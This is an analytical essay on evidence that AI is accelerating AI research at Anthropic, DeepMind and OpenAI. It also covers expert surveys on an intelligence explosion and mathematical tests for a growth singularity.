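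There are still reasons to take that judgement seriously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Anthropic had a motive to look impressive because it was about to sell shares to the public, but its earlier public statements were more cautious than METR's.

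*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August report with METR's calculation from the private version. In the public report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

A doubling of the pace of AI progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic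 had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

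### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains that a model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its software. If the two used to grow at the same rate, and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If computing power used to grow half as fast as software, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

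Software research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the speed of research rises with the square root of labour. Because AI's share of the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra considers software progress two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as productive. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest about twelve times.

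The two figures agree well, but neither was measured. In a May 2026 review, METR criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR's own research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably.

The speed-up has also been hard to measure by experiment. In February 2026 METR reported that many software developers now refused to join its study because they did not want to work without AI. These may well have been the developers whom AI helped most, so the study probably underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thought that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

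### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

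However, The News International reported that in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements may be true, because AI can do much of the work behind each new model without speeding up progress, especially if ideas are getting harder to find. The company's use of AI may also have changed during the autumn. The October finding is better evidence about acceleration because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu's remark didn't include a rate of progress.

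Anthropic may have learned to use AI in research earlier or more effectively than its rival. But if the same kind of AI greatly speeds up research at one company and not noticeably at another, the effect must depend on more than the models' ability.

### Why code and completed tasks do not measure speed-up

DeepMind's figures show that AI can write most of a company's code without a visible speed-up. If a researcher spends 30% of the working week writing code and AI does all of it instantly, the other 70% of the work still takes as long as before, so the research goes only about 1.4 times as fast. AI may also write code that nobody would otherwise have written, and people still have to direct and check AI's code. At DeepMind, a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

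In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably would not keep pace because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

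The agents performed unevenly in a November follow-up. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for running trained models (inference). The researchers who used agents most ran up computing costs of $23,000 a day.

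The time saved by an AI with a 46% success rate also depends on how long it takes to check its work and redo its failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking the AI's attempt takes half an hour. If the person does the task from scratch whenever the AI fails, the average is about 2.1 hours. Work on these tasks would go about 1.4 times as fast, and the whole project might speed up less. However, this calculation leaves out agents' ability to work overnight and try many ideas at once.

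OpenAI lists its own version of the capability index alongside lines of code and numbers of experiments. The index is the most useful of the three because only it measures whether the models get better, but it cannot show whether AI or people caused the improvement.

### Computing power, money and new methods

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, did not cause Anthropic's speedup. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave some support for this in December 2026, when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders had typically guessed too high.

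Kaplan's account makes it less likely that ever larger training runs explain the gains, but people as well as AI can improve algorithms. He called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that buys more chips for experiments may find better algorithms even if its training runs do not grow faster.

More money could pay for those chips and for more staff. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This acceleration comes largely from a change in the mix of companies, as faster-growing Anthropic makes up more of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with ten times Anthropic's revenue, and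 they grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year respectively. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

The same effect could steepen the trend in the best score from any company if a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one, but it cannot explain why Anthropic's own models started to improve faster. Money could still be a cause of that. However, Cotra assumes that Anthropic's human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate, and if so, hiring would not explain a doubling.

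A new method or a new size of model could also have caused a jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, which belongs to a larger size class than the company's earlier models. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The unreleased models in METR's data do not fit that explanation. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

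A jump combined with a steeper slope is harder to rule out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. The difference between jump and slope matters for the third claim because Mythos cannot have done the research that created it, so any jump at its release must have come from people, earlier AI systems or a larger training run. Only the steeper slope afterwards could be due to Mythos, and there are few models from which to measure it.

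### Tests that suit AI

Acceleration could also be limited to the kind of work that benchmarks measure. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so its November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

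Designing a good test is part of AI research, so this failure counts against full automation in the near future. But it was measured at only one point in time, and a low score today doesn't rule out rapid improvement. Two such measurements a year apart would be better evidence about whether progress is speeding up.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For the same models, estimates from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from Google. These ratios imply that agents reliably handled real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. From June to October, this task length also grew much more slowly at OpenAI than an extrapolation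 of METR's chart would predict.

Naam considers several objections, including that some real tasks may be impossible. If people cannot do a fifth of the tasks either, perhaps because the instructions are unclear, no AI system can reach 80%, and the horizon will look very short however capable the system is. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, may be far ahead of both companies. The size of the gap alone also does not show whether progress is accelerating, because real-work horizons could start low and still grow at the same rate. The slower growth at OpenAI is the stronger part of Naam's case, though it covers only a few months.

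### Does the speed-up feed itself?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace could settle at the new level, which would mean faster exponential growth, or each gain could speed up the next. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The published data cover only about a year since the speed-up began, which is too short to show whether the pace is still rising.

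Tom Davidson, who supplied some of the economic evidence on automated research, has since considered what METR's findings add. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop with three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than before, because a moderate improvement in AI seems to have added a great deal of labour. The third step also looks a little stronger, since some recent progress came from new training methods that gave more improvement for the same effort.

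Computing power could become a bottleneck at the second step. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, less than the 2.5- to 3-fold rise in software progress that Cotra's calculation starts from. Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but that computing power could still hold research back later. Davidson's argument depends on the third claim, because the doubling is evidence of what AI labour can achieve only if AI labour caused it.

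The evidence therefore counts more against some alternatives to an intelligence explosion than against others. Suppose, for illustration, that such a doubling by 2026 had a probability of 50% if an explosion is coming, 40% if AI gives research a temporary boost, and 10% if AI has no effect on the pace of research. Observing the doubling would multiply the odds of an explosion by five relative to no effect, but by only 1.25 relative to a temporary boost.

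The new figures can also be used in Cunningham and colleagues' test, under which the loop sustains acceleration by itself only if each one-point gain on the capability index raises research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. If its points are comparable to Epoch's, and all of Cotra's tenfold gain in labour came within one year, labour rose by about 8% per point. If labour is only half of what research needs, as Cotra assumes, total research effort rose by about 4% per point.

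Both figures are below 15%, though the second is less discouraging for supporters than Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. With the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress, the requirement falls to 7%, and whether the loop meets it depends on how much computing power limits research. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable, but expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it did not keep accelerating afterwards.

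## Whether experts still treat the singularity as a fringe idea

AI companies keep much of the evidence about AI-driven research to themselves, so outsiders have to rely partly on expert judgement, which is not the same as evidence. Experts can dismiss an idea that later proves right, or take one up because it is fashionable, profitable or frightening. Critics who call the singularity "fringe" may mean that few experts take it seriously or that little evidence supports it. The first claim has become much less accurate since 2009, but the change in expert opinion does not settle how much evidence there is.

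### The scepticism of 2009

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a panel of prominent researchers to discuss the long-term future of AI. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity". The panel wanted to reassure the public that these radical outcomes were unlikely, but some members called for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and research into how likely its different forms were.

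The chairs published no vote count or probabilities, so the strength of the scepticism is unknown. They also noted that AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. It was natural to doubt runaway growth when progress seemed slow.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) observed that some people worried about superintelligent AI while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. They surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050. Many experts therefore already expected very capable machines, whether or not they expected an intelligence explosion.

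By 2016 people were arguing over whether the singularity was a legitimate subject for debate. Eden reported that critics called it speculative, empirically unsound or even pseudo-scientific, and that an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for voicing concern about AI. He accepted that some versions of the singularity are implausible or incoherent, but complained that critics often attacked the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, in which hostile robots rise up against humanity, although nearly all serious authors reject that scenario. After years of organizing conference sessions and a book in which opponents answered one another's essays, he concluded that the debate had "barely begun". His argument shows that the hypothesis deserves a hearing, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is well supported.

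### The joint paper of September 2026

Ten years later, some of the best-known people in the field co-authored a paper on the subject, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks; Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, is also an author.

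They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and argue that one is possible. In one calculation, they assume that AI has taken over all AI research, that returns to research stay in the range Ho and Whitfill estimated from past data, and that no other bottleneck appears. The pace of progress would then rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

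The paper is more cautious than its list of authors might suggest. Chan and colleagues call the evidence "mixed and in some cases indirect", and say that AI has not yet raised researchers' productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion. They argue that the stakes justify preparing for one, which would be true even if an explosion were fairly unlikely.

The paper also adds little independent evidence. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who made some of the main estimates of returns to software research, co-wrote it, and its argument relies on the same studies of returns and computing bottlenecks that others in the debate use. Counting the paper as further support alongside those studies would count the same evidence twice. The paper does show that eminent researchers find the studies credible enough to act on.

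Opinion seems to have shifted recently. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn quotes a 3 October 2026 post by Hinton saying that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe one could happen soon.

Sceptics now also engage with the idea in detail. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who consider an intelligence explosion unlikely. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each further gain required more resources. They also estimated an economic model, which indicated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their decision to test the idea with a model suggests that they consider it worth discussing.

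### What 25 researchers said in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 people, mostly AI researchers at leading companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the premise that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

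Yet 16 of the 25 also expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, such as a shortage of computing power or data. Since 20 of the 25 thought automated AI research was among the gravest risks, at least 11 people must have held both views.

These positions are compatible. Someone who gives an explosion a 5% chance may reasonably consider it an urgent problem, just as an engineer may worry about a bridge with a 5% chance of collapse. Automated research could also be dangerous without an explosion. Several participants feared that it would concentrate power in one company, or that progress would happen out of public view. The 20 out of 25 result is good evidence that these researchers took the subject seriously, but it does not measure how many expected runaway growth.

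Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies. One participant said that anyone who raised such scenarios in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people discussed the same ideas freely in Silicon Valley. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people in China also tended to think an intelligence explosion was impossible or many years away.

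### Surveys that asked about an explosion

Surveys can reach far more people and ask about an intelligence explosion directly. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), received answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. To keep the survey short, each topic was put to only some of the participants, and 299 people answered the main question about an explosion. The survey took place in October 2023, before most of the developments that changed researchers' minds, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

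Respondents to that question judged how likely an argument was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, AI progress will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

The researchers also asked what would happen after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had asked nearly the same questions in 2016 and 2022. The table gives the median answers.

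| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explosion argument broadly correct? | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Will global technological progress be dramatically faster 2 years after high-level machine intelligence? | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Will it be dramatically faster 30 years after? | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than people at all professions 2 years after? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
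| Will it be vastly better 30 years after? | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a substantial possibility. Respondents to the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) disagreed widely about the explosion argument. Of these respondents, 29% thought it more likely right than wrong, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it more likely wrong.

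Even the first row is less relevant to a singularity than it seems. Its argument is conditional, so a person can accept it and still think that AI will not do most research for a century. The tenfold speed-up in the argument could also be a single growth spurt rather than the start of sustained acceleration.

Wording strongly affects the answers to such surveys. In 2023 researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they did not give full automation of every occupation an even chance until 2116. The two questions are so similar that their wording probably explains much of the gap of almost 70 years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs regular surveys of AI forecasts, initially misreported the answer to one of its questions. It had asked panellists what share of their panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid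 progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute reported as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the report after critics pointed out the difference.

In a smaller survey, METR (2025) and the same institute asked more precisely about acceleration. They questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general. They asked whether effective compute, a measure that combines the growth of computing power with the improvement of algorithms, would grow as much in two years, before 2029, as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

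Participants also estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration if AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The group medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most members of both groups still did not expect one. METR calls the results only suggestive because so few people took part.

In a larger survey from 2026, the median expert still expected very general AI to be decades away. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. Both forecasts could be right, since AI research may be much easier to automate than many other professions.

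### Agreement on evolution and Vickers's 95%

Scientists agree far more about evolution than about the singularity. In 2014 the Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which covers all the sciences, and 98% of them said that humans have evolved over time.

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that outsiders can safely treat a claim as established if about 95% of the relevant scientists are willing to state it as a fact, and if those scientists form a large, international and diverse community. Diversity matters because people with different training, methods and interests are unlikely to share the same bias. If they agree, the most plausible explanation is that the evidence is overwhelming.

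Human evolution easily passes Vickers's test, but the intelligence explosion fails it by a wide margin. Only 29% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 thought the argument for it was more likely right than wrong, and the median answer was the same in 2023. Opinion has probably moved since then, but even enthusiasts such as Chan and colleagues write only that an explosion "could" happen.

However, the claim that there will be no explosion also fails the test. In the 2016 survey, only 26% of researchers put the chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was correct at 20% or less. If "fringe" means that nearly everyone in the field rejects an idea, the intelligence explosion was not fringe even then. Rejecting human evolution would be fringe by that definition, since all but 2% of scientists said that humans have evolved.

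Some weaker claims have more support. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 23 (92%) did not reject the possibility of recursive self-improvement. But 25 people chosen by the interviewers are not a large or diverse community.

Vickers's standard is also hard for any forecast to meet. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, well-informed experts should not state it as fact, so almost none should agree that it will happen. Falling short of 95% agreement therefore shows that the singularity hypothesis is not established knowledge, though it may still be probable.

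### How much the opinions are worth

Some of these experts have a financial interest in the subject. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that hope to automate AI research, Horvitz works for Microsoft, and the economist Anton Korinek is affiliated with Anthropic and also holds a university post. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley, is also Meta's vice president of AI research, and that all the authors wrote in a personal capacity. A company can raise money more easily if investors believe its product will soon transform the world.

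But the paper's recommendations would restrict those companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider compulsory reporting, outside auditors, and limits on how fast AI capabilities may increase. Most of the authors also list only universities or nonprofits as employers. Financial interest is a reason to discount what company staff say about their own products, but it is a weaker explanation for the paper as a whole.

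People outside the companies have incentives too. One participant told Field and colleagues that academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, and another said that academic culture rewards criticism. If so, some academics may take an intelligence explosion more seriously than they admit. Company researchers have also seen more of the recent progress. One said that past arguments against rapid progress had "just turned out to be false". That experience is a good reason to listen to them, but participants at the companies acknowledged that people who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to join.

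Who is surveyed can matter as much as their motives. In an extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Differences in wording and date explain some of the gap, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are likely to be unusually worried about it.

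The same problem can affect surveys of experts. Suppose 30% of AI researchers believe in an intelligence explosion and are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about the future of AI. Believers would then make up 46% of respondents. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that most of the groups they checked had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but nobody knows the opinions of the 85% who did not take part.

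The interviews are more exposed to this bias. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 through published work on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, including some from a training programme in AI safety. They deliberately included sceptics and did not claim to have measured a consensus. The interviews help explain why researchers disagree, but they are not suitable for estimating how many are on each side.

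Not all experts think that present methods lead to general intelligence. In 2025, sixteen years after its sceptical panel, AAAI published another report on the future of the field. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* describes widespread doubt among the researchers consulted that current approaches would produce it. Whether AI can speed up AI research is a different question, and much has happened since, but the report shows that one prominent paper does not represent the views of the whole field.

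### Whose forecasts came true

A record of accurate forecasts is a better reason to trust an expert than fame is. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

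*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites similar errors in a 2022 forecasting tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports them in forecasts of programming ability from late 2025.

| Who made the forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI achieved it in July 2025 |
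| AI researchers, 2023 | 27 years until AI can solve famous open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | AI solved one in September 2026 |
| Todd, March 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Median expert, late 2025 | 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030 | An AI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed |

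Some of these examples are weaker than they look. The programming test had only 15 problems, so 33% means the model solved five, and one reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three. All four rows also concern mathematics or programming, where AI has advanced fastest. Experts have not always been too cautious. Grace and colleagues asked about 18 of the same milestones in 2016 and in their later surveys, and for 15 of them the expected date had moved further away.

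Forecasters who paid close attention to AI did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a 2025 survey that was open to anyone. The median forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on companies' revenue. The participants were not typical, since they expected human-level AI early, with a median date of 2030.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. The scenario was therefore closer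 to the truth than many cautious forecasts, but its most important prediction has not yet been tested.

The underestimates are evidence against the cautious forecasters' view of AI. If one forecaster gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance and another gave it 50%, the second considered the result about 22 times as probable. The underestimates are therefore relevant to how much weight superforecasters' doubts about an intelligence explosion deserve.

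But underestimates do not show that growth is runaway. If an ability doubles every six months and a forecaster expects it to double every year, after two years it will have risen 16-fold instead of the expected fourfold, even though its growth rate never changed. Like most of Kurzweil's successes, most of these underestimates are about as likely under steady exponential growth as under an explosion.

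The evidence for acceleration is better when a forecast extends an existing trend and still comes out too low. Todd's forecast is an example, because its figures were meant to show what would happen if the trend continued. But percentage scores are an unreliable measure of acceleration, because they usually rise slowly near the bottom of a test and quickly through the middle, even when the underlying ability grows at a constant rate.

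### Responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams takes this record seriously but doubts that superintelligence is about to transform the world, a position he calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, does not dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, and does not assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce. The doubts are about speed and scale, partly because of the low starting probability that Thorstad also stresses.

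Williams, however, knows of no decisive argument against those who expect an intelligence explosion, so a sceptic has to admit that they may be right. In his view, the best objections show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and social change more gradual than those people expect. The objections do not show that they are wrong about where AI is heading.

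This is a strong argument for preparing for much more capable AI. It supports the singularity hypothesis less strongly, because AI could surpass people at everything without its growth ever accelerating.

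## What evidence would make a prediction of runaway acceleration compelling

Responsible sceptics and their opponents mostly agree on the facts about recent progress in AI. To settle their disagreement, they need observations for which the two sides predict different results. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, invited people from AI companies, universities, government and civil society to a closed workshop to look for such observations.

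### Why new data may not settle the argument

Participants kept talking past one another because they pictured the automation of AI research in different ways, according to Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*. Their account of the workshop describes four models:

- Explosion: AI does more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and obstacles give way soon after they appear.
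- Fizzle: AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the improvements compounding, and progress levels off early.
- Amdahl's law, which takes its name from a rule about computer programs: AI speeds up some tasks, but the tasks it cannot do hold back the whole process.
- Expanding pie: whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people stay at the centre of it.

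In all four models, AI does a growing share of today's research tasks for a while, so growth in that share cannot show which model is right.

Toner and colleagues found that both the people who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could explain away contrary data. In 2025, for example, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected a plateau could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected an explosion could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. Similarly, if AI takes over more research tasks, one person could see the start of an explosion, while another could argue that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and that progress will stall when those run out.

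These replies are reasonable, but they protect the original view from testing unless they come with predictions. Someone who blames the tools should give a date by which better tools will fix the problem. A sceptic who says the remaining tasks are different in kind should be able to name some that AI will still fail at in two years.

The most informative evidence may also arrive late. Toner and colleagues arrange the work of AI research on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and warn that data about them may not appear until shortly before full automation. In the meantime, they suggest timing how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. They also think a huge acceleration could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems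 began to operate outside it.

In the most extreme case, outsiders might never recognize runaway acceleration. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes a hypothetical society of software minds that run faster and faster. Human observers could at first record its activity and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually the activity might look like random noise. Convincing evidence therefore has to come early, while people can still follow events.

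### What a finite stretch of data cannot show

Ord identifies a problem that would remain even if companies published everything. The growth equation dA/dt = kA^r assumes that the exponent r is the same at every level of ability. Ord replaces it with a more general equation:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f(A) is the speed of improvement at level A, and it can follow any pattern. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from the present level, A₀, to infinity is the sum of all these times:

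time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the sum is finite, growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense. But the sum covers every level of ability, and researchers can measure f(A) only at levels that AI has already reached. The exponent could later cross 1 in either direction, so these measurements cannot prove or exclude an explosion. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it.

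A prediction must also account for the time feedback takes. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap. In AI development, one turn of the loop can take months. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many turns fit in before that date. The generation time, or the length of one turn, must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. In the table, the first turn always takes 12 months.

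| How the generation time shrinks | Time for 10 turns | Time for 100 turns | Time for infinitely many turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second turn takes 1/2 as long as the first, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on | 35 months | 62 months | Infinite |
| Each turn takes 10% less time than the one before | 78 months | Just under 120 months | 120 months |
| Each turn takes half as long as the one before | Just under 24 months | Just under 24 months | 24 months |

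The loop in the first row stays ahead of the one in the second row for more than 12,000 turns, but only the second can produce a singularity. Someone who compared only their first hundred turns would therefore misjudge which loop could do so. If the generation time shrinks fast enough, even a small, constant improvement each time is enough to produce a singularity, as long as ability has no ceiling.

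In practice, generation times probably have a minimum. Ord's examples of loops range from decades, for inventing a successor to today's chip-printing technology, to seconds, for rewriting the software around an AI model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of gains. Ord considers it plausible that growth will accelerate while generation times fall, settle into exponential growth at a faster rate than before once they reach their minimum, and finally level off.

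Such exponential growth could still be extremely fast. If each generation is 50% better than the last, AI improves 1.5-fold a year when a generation takes 12 months, but about 130-fold a year when it takes one month. The singularity hypothesis requires a radical break, not infinite growth, so its supporters mainly need to show how far the generation time can fall and how much each generation will improve on the last.

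A rising growth rate is not enough to show that a quantity is approaching a mathematical singularity, the point at which it would become infinite. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% in the first month, and the growth rate then rises by ten percentage points every month. After a year, the measure is about 310 times its starting level. This growth is faster than exponential, but the measure stays finite however long it continues.

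In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises by the same factor every time the quantity doubles. In this example, the rate rises fivefold as the quantity first grows from 1 to 2.4, but by the end of the year a doubling raises the rate only from 110% to 120%. To show that growth is hyperbolic, a forecaster has to compare the growth rate with the size of the quantity, not just with the date.

The choice of measure can even create a false singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from his choice of coordinates. Time horizons could mislead in a similar way because, as Ord points out, they would become infinite if a system merely stopped making mistakes at routine computer work. They also measure the length of tasks rather than how quickly AI can build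 its successor, so they could rise even if the generation time didn't fall.

### Counting neutrons in the first reactor

A better test would measure the feedback itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a reproduction number for AI progress:

R = (research gain × share passed on) / rate at which progress gets harder

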